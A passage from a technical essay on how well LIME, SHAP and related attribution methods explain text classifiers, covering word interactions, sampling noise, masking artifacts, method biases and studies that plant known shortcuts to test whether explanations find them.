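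Trained networks also show signs of redundancy. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, note that when a classifier is confident, changing its prediction usually requires removing many words.

Shapley values are the same whether two words are both needed or either one is enough, because each word scores 0.5 in both cases. The dividends differ. The pair has a dividend of +1 if both words are needed, but if either is enough, each word has a dividend of +1 and the pair has a dividend of −1.

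A word's score can therefore vary between texts even when the classifier's rule stays the same, and it can be low even when the classifier uses the word as a shortcut. Redundancy is one way a shortcut can get the low score that the argument about hidden shortcuts requires. How often this happens in practice depends on how many other cues usually appear with the shortcut.

### What LIME and Anchors recover from simple rules

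Mardaoui and Garreau prove which words LIME will highlight when a classifier follows a known if-then rule about which words are present. If the classifier outputs 1 only when all the words in some set are present, LIME gives those words equal, large scores and every other word a score near zero. The result extends to more complicated rules because LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model. For example, if a rule outputs 1 when a review contains "food", or when it contains both "about" and "everything", LIME highlights all three words and scores "food" highest. For linear classifiers, they prove that a word's score is roughly proportional to its coefficient times its weight in the text.

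Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tried a rule with the same structure, "(not and bad) or good". The Shapley values for this rule show how much the scores can vary while the rule stays fixed:

| Words from the rule in the review | "good" | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | | |
| not | | 0 | |
| good, not | 1 | 0 | |
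| not, bad | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| good, not, bad | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On a review containing all three words, LIME gave "good" the highest score and gave "not" and "bad" equal, smaller ones. Lopardo and Garreau compared it with Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME. Anchors searches for the shortest list of words that keeps the prediction the same in at least 95% of copies of the text in which other words are masked at random. It returned only "good". This is correct by that criterion, since "good" is enough by itself, but it leaves out the other half of the rule.

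Lopardo and colleagues prove that Anchors masks each word outside the list independently, with a probability of exactly 50%. They also found that, as a result, repeating a word can remove it from the explanation. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good", Anchors returns both words. But if "very" appears five times, Anchors leaves it out. Because each occurrence is masked separately, all five disappear in only 1 copy out of 32. Keeping "good" therefore preserves the prediction in about 97% of copies, which is above the 95% threshold. With four occurrences the figure is about 94%, so "very" stays in the explanation. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word at once, so its scores for such a rule do not depend on repetition.

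Lopardo and Garreau also compared the methods on logistic classifiers, where the words that contribute most to a prediction are known. They measured the overlap between these words and the words in each explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Anchors, the overlap averaged 0.67 on restaurant reviews but only 0.22 on IMDB reviews. LIME did better overall and took less time.

These results are evidence that LIME's highlights are not arbitrary. LIME tends to find the words that a rule uses and that affect the classification of the text. However, the proofs cover classifiers that use only word counts, so they do not extend to a network such as BERT, which also uses word order. Even in these simple cases, LIME highlights only the rule's words that occur in the review, and it does not show whether they affect the classification together or separately.

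### Context dependence as a correct description

Arguably, a word's score should differ between texts when its effect on the classifier differs. If "not" matters only before a sentiment word, its score should be high there and zero elsewhere, and a method that gave it the same score everywhere would misdescribe the classifier. Each row in the table above correctly describes the average effect of adding each word to that review, but a reader would be wrong to treat the row as a rule for all reviews.

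I think the reply is right about the scores, but they are still not enough to find the rule. A text of 20 words has more than a million Harsanyi dividends, which the Shapley values compress into 20 numbers. Quite different rules can produce the same 20 numbers, as the case of two words scoring 0.5 showed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where a classifier compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" appears in both, but highlighting it does not show that this match is why it matters.

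### Scoring pairs and groups

One remedy is to report joint effects instead of dividing them among single words. For pairs, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index gives each word the effect it has alone and each pair its joint effect, plus a share of the effects of larger groups that contain the pair. In "not good", it assigns +1 to "good", 0 to "not" and −2 to the pair.

When cues are redundant, the index makes the shortcut visible again. In the example with five cues, each cue scores 1, as it would alone, and each of the ten pairs scores −0.4. The total is still 5 − 4 = 1, but the rating no longer looks weak, and the negative pair scores show that the cues overlap.

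*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) directly measures how much one word changes another's score. It treats the score of "good" as a payoff and divides it among the other words of the text with a second Shapley calculation. In "not good", the score of 0 for "good" splits into +1 from "good" itself and −1 from "not". The same calculation works for any scoring method that can run on masked texts.

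Baniecki and colleagues applied it to Gemma 3, a language model from Google, using a scoring method that traces the output back through the network. In a prompt about radiology, the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while removing "pulmonary" would have raised the score of "embolism". So two words can affect each other's scores differently, and a single score for the pair would hide this. They describe these results as a qualitative showcase on a few prompts.

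The main obstacle is the number of combinations. A review of 230 tokens has 26,335 pairs and about two million triples. Kang and colleagues report that earlier interaction methods could handle only around 20 inputs. Their method, SPEX, scales to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter, so it can fail when many small interactions drive the output. It chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, and uses the outputs to identify which groups of words have large effects.

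SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 inputs, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees learn effects with this structure well, so *ProxySPEX* fits a set of trees to the model's outputs on masked texts and reads the interactions off the trees.

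The ProxySPEX experiments also give a sense of how much single-word scores miss. One experiment tested how well different explanations predict a sentiment classifier's output on new, randomly masked copies of IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words. A linear fit with one coefficient per word stopped improving with more copies, while ProxySPEX kept improving. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the linear fit. The copies had about half their words masked, unlike real reviews, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary text.

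Other recent methods use interactions in the calculation but still return one score per word. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds selected interaction terms to Kernel SHAP's linear model to estimate Shapley values more accurately, but a more accurate Shapley value for "good" in "not good" is still zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of curvature, meaning how the effect of a small change to a token varies as the token changes. Its formula measures each token's curvature separately and produces a score that is never negative, so it cannot show which words act together or in which direction.

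It is less clear whether people can use lists of interactions. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to match the full accuracy of their fitted trees, far more than the handful of words LIME normally shows. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow, and Baniecki and colleagues warn of a greater mental burden on the user.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases. They tested BERT and a similar model, BART, on tasks that involve comparing two passages. Phrase pairs did best on most measures, including how much they helped another model, trained to stand in for human readers, predict the classifier's decisions. But when they removed the same number of highlighted tokens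 from each text, single-token explanations were better at identifying tokens whose removal changed the prediction. Every pair linked one passage to the other, so the study did not test pairs within a single passage, such as "not good" or the two halves of a rating.

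## Scores that come from the explanation method and not from the model

Interactions explain why a word's score can change from one text to the next while the classifier follows the same rule, but not why it can change between two LIME runs on the same text. Some words rank high because of the random choice of masked copies, because those copies are unlike normal text, or because the method tends to give higher scores to certain tokens and positions. Rare words can also score high for a reason that looks like an artifact of the method but, in one well-understood case, comes from the classifier.

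### Too few masked copies

LIME estimates its scores from a random sample of masked copies, so each score has a sampling error. Suppose half of $n$ copies keep a certain word and half lack it. The difference between the average outputs of the two halves has a standard error of about

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the output across copies for reasons unrelated to the word. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, LIME's default of 5,000 copies gives an error of about 0.006. LIME's actual error is somewhat larger, because it gives little weight to copies with many words masked.

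An error of 0.006 is harmless in a short review where "superb" scores 0.30. It matters much more in a long document, where many more words can get large scores by chance. If a hospital report has 1,000 distinct words and nearly all of them are irrelevant, about ten irrelevant words will score beyond ±0.015 by chance, enough to fill a top-ten list. The next run draws different copies, so a different ten words will get these scores. Real effects also tend to be smaller in long texts, because redundant cues split the score.

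Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores settle down as the number of copies grows. Their guarantee, leaving out constants, requires

$$n \gtrsim \max\left\{M^2 d^9 e^{10/\nu^2},\; M d^5 e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

copies for a text with $d$ distinct words. Here $M$ is the largest output the classifier can give, $\epsilon$ is the error one will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the tolerated probability of exceeding it. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the first term by 512. At the default $\nu$ of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about $10^{69}$, so the guarantee is useless as a guide to how many copies to make. In practice LIME does far better on short texts. On restaurant reviews with 29 and 35 distinct words, Mardaoui and Garreau ran it 100 times at the default settings, and the scores matched their theoretical values well.

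Long texts can need many more copies. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) used LIME to find the 40 most important words in each of a set of cancer pathology reports, which a neural network had sorted by tumor site and type. The reports ran to as many as 3,000 tokens. With 5,000 copies, the explanations changed from run to run. After repeated runs on hundreds of reports, they judged about 50,000 copies to be close to the minimum for repeatable results. They give no numerical criterion for "repeatable", so the figure is a rule of thumb for texts of this length. By the formula above, going from 5,000 to 50,000 copies would cut the error by a factor of only about 3.2.

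Dhaubhadel and colleagues estimate that explaining 1,000 reports with LIME would take roughly 80 hours, compared with 50 minutes for a method that uses the network's gradients. SHAP was also too slow for them, so they switched to the gradient method.

SHAP has the same sampling error whenever it estimates Shapley values from random samples. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), researchers ran two such estimators, one of them Kernel SHAP, 50 times on each input and tested which ranks were stable. Allowing a 5% error rate, they could not verify even the top feature on more than a quarter of the inputs. On the best inputs, the order of the top six features was stable.

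Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP, avoids random sampling. According to SHAP's documentation, it arranges the words in a hierarchy of groups and divides the credit first among large groups and then within them. The number of model runs needed for an exact result grows with the square of the text's length instead of doubling with each word. For a review of 230 tokens, the square is about 53,000. Repeated runs agree, but the scores depend on how the hierarchy groups the words. They equal ordinary Shapley values when the model is linear and can differ from them when words interact.

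### Text that nobody would write

More copies do not help if the classifier responds to them in a way that it would never respond to real text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which word deletion can reduce to "movie bad". If a classifier was trained only on ordinary sentences, its output for such fragments may be a poor guide to how it classifies the original.

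Suppose a ten-word review contains "superb", and a classifier gives a row of ten placeholders a 0.20 probability of being positive. Restoring any word raises the probability by 0.03 because the text looks more normal, and restoring "superb" adds another 0.40, so the full review gets 0.90. SHAP, and LIME without its penalty, both give "superb" 0.43 and every other word 0.03. The nine small scores measure how much a placeholder lowers the probability, regardless of the word it replaces. They don't affect the ranking here because this effect is the same for every word. But if the output depended heavily on, say, whether the final full stop was still there, the full stop could outrank words that carry the review's meaning.

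Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study such a drift, known as missingness bias. In their opening example, a classifier correctly finds a tumor in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out parts of the image that do not show the tumor. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked inputs ($q_c$) and on intact ones ($p_c$):

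$$D=\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a classifier labels 50% of intact reviews negative but 80% of masked ones, $D$ is 0.19. If masking leaves the shares unchanged, $D$ is 0. The measure counts any shift as a distortion, although a classifier that has lost most of its evidence must still predict a class, and favouring one may be a sensible default.

In tests that included a language model answering medical exam questions, the drift grew with the share of the input that was missing. This makes Kernel SHAP more vulnerable than LIME, because Kernel SHAP gives much more weight to nearly empty copies of the text. The total of the SHAP scores also depends on the classifier's output for a text made only of placeholders, because the scores must add up to the difference between that output and the output for the full text.

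Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute and leaves the classifier unchanged. They fit a linear adjustment to its outputs so that predictions on masked inputs agree better with those on the intact originals. LIME and SHAP then picked out features that better preserved the prediction on their own, though the comparison in the paper is for brain scans. The adjustment can remove a general lean towards one class, but it cannot correct an odd response to one particular fragment because it works only from the classifier's outputs.

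### The hospital notes

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* shows these problems in practice. A team in Ljubljana took 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones and trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to predict whether each patient had stayed longer than the median. The summaries ran from hundreds to over a thousand tokens, and the model processed up to 1,024 tokens of each. The team then examined LIME's explanations in three demonstrations.

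In the first test, they removed LIME's ten top tokens from each of 20 summaries, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Removing the first one or two usually caused a sharp drop in the model's confidence, but after three or four, further removals changed little. Removing random tokens caused a gentler decline. The top of the list therefore did reflect something the model used, but a reader who interpreted all ten words would mostly be looking at words that had little effect. However, the test shares a weakness with LIME, because both evaluate the model on texts with missing words.

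The second demonstration pooled the top ten LIME tokens from each of 20 of these summaries. The resulting list of frequent tokens included underscores, numbers and function words. After filtering, the list looked far more medical, with terms such as "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" near the top.

The team attributes the high scores of the uninformative tokens to their frequency or their place in the document, but did not test this. LIME deletes all of a word's occurrences together, so removing "and" from a long summary deletes dozens of words, while removing "cystoscopy" may delete only one or two. "And" could then score high because removing it changes the text more. SHAP would not have this problem, since it normally masks each occurrence separately. Sampling error could also have contributed, because the summaries are long. The team lists instability among LIME's faults but did not compare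 repeated runs.

The underscores are probably redaction marks, standing where a name or a date used to be. The summaries come from a hospital database called MIMIC-IV, and both its documentation and PhysioNet, the site that distributes it, say that each piece of identifying information in the notes was replaced with exactly three underscores. Patients who stay longer may see more doctors and have more dated entries, in which case the number of redactions would predict the length of stay. That would be a systematic shortcut, and a filter that removes symbols would delete the evidence for it. The team treats the underscores as formatting artifacts and warns only that filtering may discard parts of meaningful phrases. Nobody has checked whether the model uses them, which would require changing the number of redaction marks and measuring the effect on the prediction.

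In the third demonstration, the team wrote an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 masked versions of it. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One of these was missing the word "chest", the shortness of breath, the abnormal blood marker and the plan to admit her, but still got 0.778. Some of the 86 had only ten tokens left.

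This is weaker evidence than it first appears. A high probability for a fragment is an artifact only if the fragment no longer contains what the model relied on, and the team does not report what probability the model gave the intact note. The intact note was also unlike anything in the training data, which consisted of long summaries about kidney stones. The note has fewer than 50 words and describes a suspected heart problem. The demonstration does show that this model gives confident answers to broken text, and LIME's regression uses those answers as ordinary data.

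### Filling the gaps with real words

One remedy is to replace masked words with natural ones. Mihaila and colleagues make only 20 copies of each text and have a language model fill the gaps, leaving the other words unchanged. They tell it to choose words that preserve the predicted label in half of the copies and words that push the text towards a different label in the other half.

They tested the method on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three collections, and measured how well its top words matched the words that human annotators had marked as important. On sentences from movie reviews, a marked word outranked an unmarked one with probability 0.681. This was 34% better than LIME, so LIME's result was close to the 0.5 expected from random scores.

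This result does not show that the new explanations describe the classifier better, because the annotators mark the words that ought to matter. If a classifier relies on redaction marks, an accurate explanation will differ from the annotations and score lower. The method also uses a second model, and every score depends partly on which words that model treats as neutral or label-changing.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and argues that this removes their meaning without producing unnatural input. This is somewhat plausible for BERT, which was trained partly to predict masked words. But that training masked only about 15% of the tokens, and LIME often masks more than half. A classifier fine-tuned on ordinary reviews also has not been trained to judge sentiment from masked ones.

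### Preferences for certain tokens and positions

An explanation method may also favour some tokens or positions regardless of what the classifier has learned. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for such preferences by generating texts of 20 tokens and labelling them at random, so that there was nothing to learn. One collection mixed the word "table", the word "the" and periods. Another contained only periods and commas, and a third had different punctuation marks in random order. Each had 8,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing.

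They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times on each collection, with different random seeds. As expected, accuracy stayed around chance. Then they applied six explanation methods, including LIME and Partition SHAP, and recorded the highest-scoring token in every test text. If there were no preference for any position, that token should fall in each of the 20 positions equally often.

The measure of bias is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the observed distribution and an even one, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. A distance of about 0.2 would result if the top token fell three times as often in one half of the positions as in the other. The results for position were:

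| Texts | LIME, BERT | LIME, ModernBERT | Partition SHAP, BERT | Partition SHAP, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", periods | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| periods and commas | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| different punctuation marks | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

A simple gradient score was the most biased method, reaching 0.66 on periods and commas. LIME and Partition SHAP were also biased, but less so. Their token bias was small in the first two collections (0.09 or less) and around 0.2 for the different punctuation marks. ModernBERT showed less position bias than BERT on average in two of the three collections but more token bias in all of them, so using a newer model did not solve the problem.

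It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the methods. A network trained on random labels may still acquire arbitrary biases, such as reacting more strongly to late tokens, and an accurate explanation would show them. Kamp and colleagues pooled ten training runs to even out biases specific to one run, but all ten started from the same pre-trained model. They acknowledge that the distance in the table combines the model's bias with the method's. Their evidence against the methods is that six of them, applied to the same networks, gave higher scores to different positions, so at least some must add a bias of their own.

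The effects behind these rankings were also tiny. In the one collection with a reported figure, removing LIME's top token changed the predicted probability by about 0.01 on average. When 20 scores are all near zero, a slight bias toward one token is enough to rank it first. A reader would have noticed that none of the scores mattered by looking at their sizes, but not by looking only at the highlighted word.

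A second experiment used a task that the models could learn, with accuracy above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, either all describing causes and effects or all not, and was tested with its sentences in all six orders. The top token should therefore fall equally often in the first, second and third sentence. For ModernBERT on the causal texts, LIME's top tokens were spread almost evenly, with a distance of 0.01, while Partition SHAP's distance was 0.11. Partition SHAP's hierarchy may contribute to this, since a token's place in it depends on its neighbours, but the experiment did not test that.

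On causal texts, LIME's top tokens for BERT were mostly sensible verbs, such as "produce", "increases" and "weaken". On non-causal texts, the explanation methods' top tokens were more often function words and punctuation. No particular word makes a text non-causal, so the methods had no strong cue to pick. The same problem likely produces sporadic tokens wherever a class is defined by the absence of something, as in "no sign of disease" or "not spam".

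### Rare words in a linear classifier

Some high scores for odd words are correct. Many older text classifiers represent a text by its TF-IDF values (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which are high for words that occur often in the text but in few others. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, a word that occurs in $N_j$ of $N$ texts has the inverse document frequency

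$$v_j=\ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

The word's TF-IDF value, $\phi_j$, is the number of times it occurs in the text multiplied by $v_j$, and then divided by a number that gives every text's list of values the same length. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a learned coefficient, $\lambda_j$, and adds up the results. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's score for the word is then approximately

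$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

The product $\lambda_j\phi_j$ is the word's exact contribution to the classifier's output. The factor of 1.36 arises because the TF-IDF vector is always scaled to the same length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. The factor is the same for every word, so it does not affect the ranking. The proof assumes a very large $\nu$ and a text in which no single word dominates, but the formula also matched LIME's scores at the default setting.

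In a collection of 25,000 reviews, a word found in only one review has an inverse document frequency of $\ln(25{,}001/2)+1\approx 10.4$, while a word found in 5,000 has one of $\ln(25{,}001/5{,}001)+1\approx 2.6$. If both occur once in a review and have equal coefficients, the rare word scores four times as high, ignoring the division by length. The common word would have to occur four times to get the same score.

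SHAP does the same, but first subtracts the word's average value over all texts. That average is practically zero for the rare word, so its score barely changes. The common word occurs in a fifth of the reviews, so it loses about a fifth of its score, and the gap between the two words grows from fourfold to about fivefold.

These scores are faithful to the classifier, which gives the rare word four times the influence. The word is still a sporadic token because it is so rare, and a coefficient learned from a single review may only reflect how that review happened to be labeled. But the coefficient is part of the model, so no improvement to LIME would or should remove its effect from the explanation. The same weighting can also push rare words up a ranking that averages scores over many texts.

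The result does not carry over to neural classifiers. BERT receives tokens without any weight for rarity, so if a rare name scores high in an explanation of BERT, inverse document frequency is not the reason. BERT's output is also not a sum of separate contributions. Mardaoui and Garreau left non-linear models of this kind to future work, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* needed a separate analysis for a model built on attention, the mechanism that networks such as BERT use to combine information from different tokens.

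### Separating noise from the model's behavior

The easiest check is to run the method again on the same text and the same trained classifier with a new random seed, the number that determines which masked copies of the text it draws. Ten runs give each word an average score and a spread. If one word averages 0.012 and another 0.004, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.006, a single run would put the two words in the wrong order about one time in six. Averaging the ten runs cuts that to about one in 700.

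*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on scanned pages, summarizes the agreement between $R$ runs as the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho\left(\xi^{(a)},\xi^{(b)}\right)$$

Here $\xi^{(a)}$ is the list of scores from run $a$, and the correlation $\rho$ is 1 when two runs rank everything the same way. For long texts, $\rho$ can be misleadingly low even if the top ten words never change, because hundreds of words with scores near zero change places in every run. The number of top-ten words that two runs share is closer to what a reader needs to know.

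The spread between runs is also the minimum that any other difference in scores must exceed to count as an effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) applied this minimum in a study of how explanations of tabular data change when numbers are grouped into ranges. With five or more ranges, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. Someone who compared one run before grouping with one run after could have mistaken noise for an effect.

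The next check is to change the placeholder. One can delete the words or replace them with a mask token or neutral words, and then compare the top words again. SHAP's text masker has a setting for the placeholder. The number of copies and the choice of placeholder also affect whether the methods find shortcuts that experimenters have planted.

The width $\nu$, a setting that LIME has and SHAP doesn't, is worth varying too. In one review that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the word "came" had a negative score when $\nu$ was about 0.1 and a positive one when it was above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

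| What happens to a top word | Likely source of its score |
|---|---|
| It drops out when the seed changes | Sampling error |
| It survives new seeds but drops out with another placeholder | The classifier's response to unnatural text |
| It survives both | The classifier's use of the word, or a preference of the method that neither change affects |

The last row is ambiguous because a preference for the end of a text would survive both changes. Moving a sentence, where this does not alter the meaning, shows whether the score moves with the word or stays with the position. One can also follow the design of Kamp and colleagues and train a second classifier on the same texts with shuffled labels, to see which tokens score highest when the labels follow no rule. Rerunning Partition SHAP with new seeds cannot expose a word that ranks highest for the wrong reason, because its scores do not depend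 on random draws and the word will rank highest every time.

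## Whether the scores find shortcuts known to be there

Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in an ordinary classifier, so researchers can't count how many its explanations miss. Instead, they plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know what a correct explanation should highlight. In such tests, LIME nearly always finds a single token that fully determines the label, but often misses half of a two-token shortcut. SHAP's scores for planted words shrink when the shortcut is weaker or takes many forms. In an experiment with images, explanations gave little help to people who did not already know what to look for.

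### Planting a shortcut

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) start with a real collection of labelled texts and invent a rule, for example that any text containing the made-up token "#0" has label 0 and any text containing "#1" has label 1. They then copy some of the texts, insert these tokens at random places and relabel the copies by the rule, whatever the text says. Adding the copies makes the collection 20% larger. They train one model on the enlarged collection and another of the same kind on the original.

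They next check that the first model really uses the shortcut, with a test set in which every text contains the planted tokens and has the label that the rule prescribes. As expected, the models with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, while those without it scored 50%, no better than guessing. The rest of the text was no help in predicting these labels, so the models with the shortcut must have relied on the planted tokens. Yet on ordinary texts the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the usual accuracy test would not have exposed it.

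They planted three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label on its own.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10". To stop the models from reacting to only one token of a pair, they also inserted single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels.

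Their main measure is precision. If a shortcut has $k$ tokens, precision is the share of them that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens of a text, averaged over all the texts in the test set $D$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

For a single planted token, precision is the same as consistency if only the top word of each text counts as a high score. For a pair of tokens, a method that always finds one and never the other has a precision of 0.5. The second measure, depth, is the average number of tokens a reader must go through from the top of the ranking to see the whole shortcut.

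### LIME on made-up tokens

Bastings and colleagues used short sentences from movie reviews (SST2), full IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They did not test SHAP. The table gives the results for BERT, with LIME masking words by replacing them with the token for unknown words.

| Texts | Shortcut | LIME precision, 100 copies | LIME precision, 3,000 copies | LIME depth, 3,000 copies | Gradient norm precision |
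|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | single token | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 |
| SST2 | token in context | 0.80 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.99 |
| SST2 | ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.77 | 5 | 1.00 |
| IMDB | single token | 0.91 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | token in context | 0.62 | 0.77 | 97 | 0.87 |
| IMDB | ordered pair | 0.44 | 0.71 | 56 | 0.96 |
| Toxicity | single token | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity | token in context | 0.54 | 0.59 | 77 | 0.99 |
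| Toxicity | ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.78 | 21 | 1.00 |

With 3,000 masked copies, LIME put the single token first in at least 98% of texts. This is a strong result because a random ranking would almost never do so in a long review. The result held even though the planted label agreed with the rest of the text in about half the cases, where LIME could have attributed part of the prediction to the review's sentiment.

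Results for pairs were much worse. In the toxicity comments, precision for the token in context was 0.59, barely better than always finding one of the two tokens. On IMDB, LIME's precision for the same shortcut was 0.77, which means that it put both tokens at the top in at least 54% of the reviews. But the average depth was 97, so the missing token must have averaged below 200th place in the other reviews. IMDB reviews average somewhat over 200 tokens, so LIME ranked this token close to last. Since the ranking runs from positive to negative scores, a reader would conclude that the token had counted against the prediction. Bastings and colleagues do not explain why this happens.

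Using only 100 copies hurt results most when the text was long or the shortcut had two parts. Increasing the number from 1,000 to 3,000 made little difference. The choice of placeholder also mattered. On SST2, LIME's precision for the token in context was 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with BERT's mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the mask token does worse because it doesn't appear in BERT's training for the classification task. Deletion did worse than the unknown-word token on average, but slightly better on IMDB.

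The last column of the table shows a much simpler method, the gradient norm. It measures the overall size of the output's response to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token, but not its direction. On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly every planted token of every kind. On the LSTM, it found only about half of each pair, and on toxicity comments it ranked even a single token first in only 37% of texts. LIME was more dependable on the LSTM, with a precision of 1.00 for single tokens and 0.66 to 0.85 for the rest.

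The gradient method was also sensitive to small changes. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking their overall size cut its precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. An explanation method that works on one model therefore needs a new test before anyone relies on it for another. The methods also disagree on ordinary text. For one movie-review sentence, the gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, and LIME gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that BERT was reacting to famous names would find support in the gradient norm's score and evidence against it in LIME's.

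These figures come from one trained model and one run for each setting, so differences of a few hundredths may not mean much. The gap between single tokens and pairs is far larger and appears in all three collections.

### Actor names in movie reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names, which would not look out of place in a real review, unlike a token such as "#0". They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to label short excerpts from IMDB reviews as positive or negative.

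A program replaced each mention of an actor in the reviews with a slot. In a small number of training reviews, the researchers filled the slot with one of two names. The "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and the "bad" actor only in negative ones. The pairs included Morgan Freeman with Adam Sandler and Meryl Streep with Kristen Stewart, and the researchers assigned these roles arbitrarily. They shortened each review to two sentences, chosen around the name if there was one.

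For the test, each of about 10,000 reviews appeared with its original name, with the "good" actor and with the "bad" one. The names made a large difference to the share of reviews that GPT-2 classified correctly:

| Review | "Good" actor | Original name | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78% | 84.09% | 54.30% |
| Negative | 33.43% | 69.91% | 87.41% |

In models trained with the shortcut in 0.3% of reviews, the wrong name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. At 1%, GPT-2 followed the name almost regardless of the review's content, and even 0.1% had a clear effect. With names in 0.1% of reviews, accuracy still fell by 4 points when only 80% of a name's reviews had the matching label.

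The paper gives its default setting as 0.3% in one place and 0.03% in another. It also gives the default as 72 reviews, which is about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews.

### Tracing the name through the network

Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carried the shortcut. They ran the model on a positive review with the "bad" actor and again with a neutral name of the same length. They copied internal values from the second run into the first, one component at a time, to see which components changed the label.

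The effect was concentrated in a few attention heads near the end of the network. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to a later one. These heads moved information from the name to the position where GPT-2 produces its label. An early layer had already added information to the name that the heads could use.

To check this account, they gave the model reviews with a neutral name but copied in the values that the "bad" name would have produced along this path. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. The name itself had lowered it to 63.5%, so the path accounted for more than half of the shortcut's effect.

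They turned this finding into a new scoring method, Head-based Token Attribution. It first selects the heads whose output clearly favours one label. The score of token $i$ is then

$$\text{HTA}(i)=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal H}A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot LD\!\left(x_i^{\,l-1}W^{l,h}_{VO}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of selected heads, and $(l,h)$ is head $h$ in layer $l$. The attention weight $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ measures how strongly the head draws on token $i$ when it writes to the final position, $T$. The vector $x_i^{\,l-1}$ represents the token as it enters the layer, and the matrix $W^{l,h}_{VO}$ turns this vector into what the head would pass on. $LD$ measures how much that output would favour one label over the other. A token scores high if it carries information about the label and a selected head attends to it.

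The method needs one run of the model, while LIME uses thousands. The paper gives LIME's number of masked copies as 3,000 in the main text and 1,000 in the appendix. Either number is probably enough for two-sentence excerpts, because Bastings and colleagues gained little by going from 1,000 to 3,000.

### LIME against the new method

Each test used 1,000 positive reviews, once with the "bad" actor's name and once with a random name. A good method should give the "bad" actor's name a higher score than the random one. Eshuijs and colleagues ignored the sign of the scores and combined the scores of a name's tokens by taking either their sum or their maximum.

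They used two measures of how well the scores separated the names. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted name scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Cohen's $d$ measures the distance between the two average scores relative to their spread:

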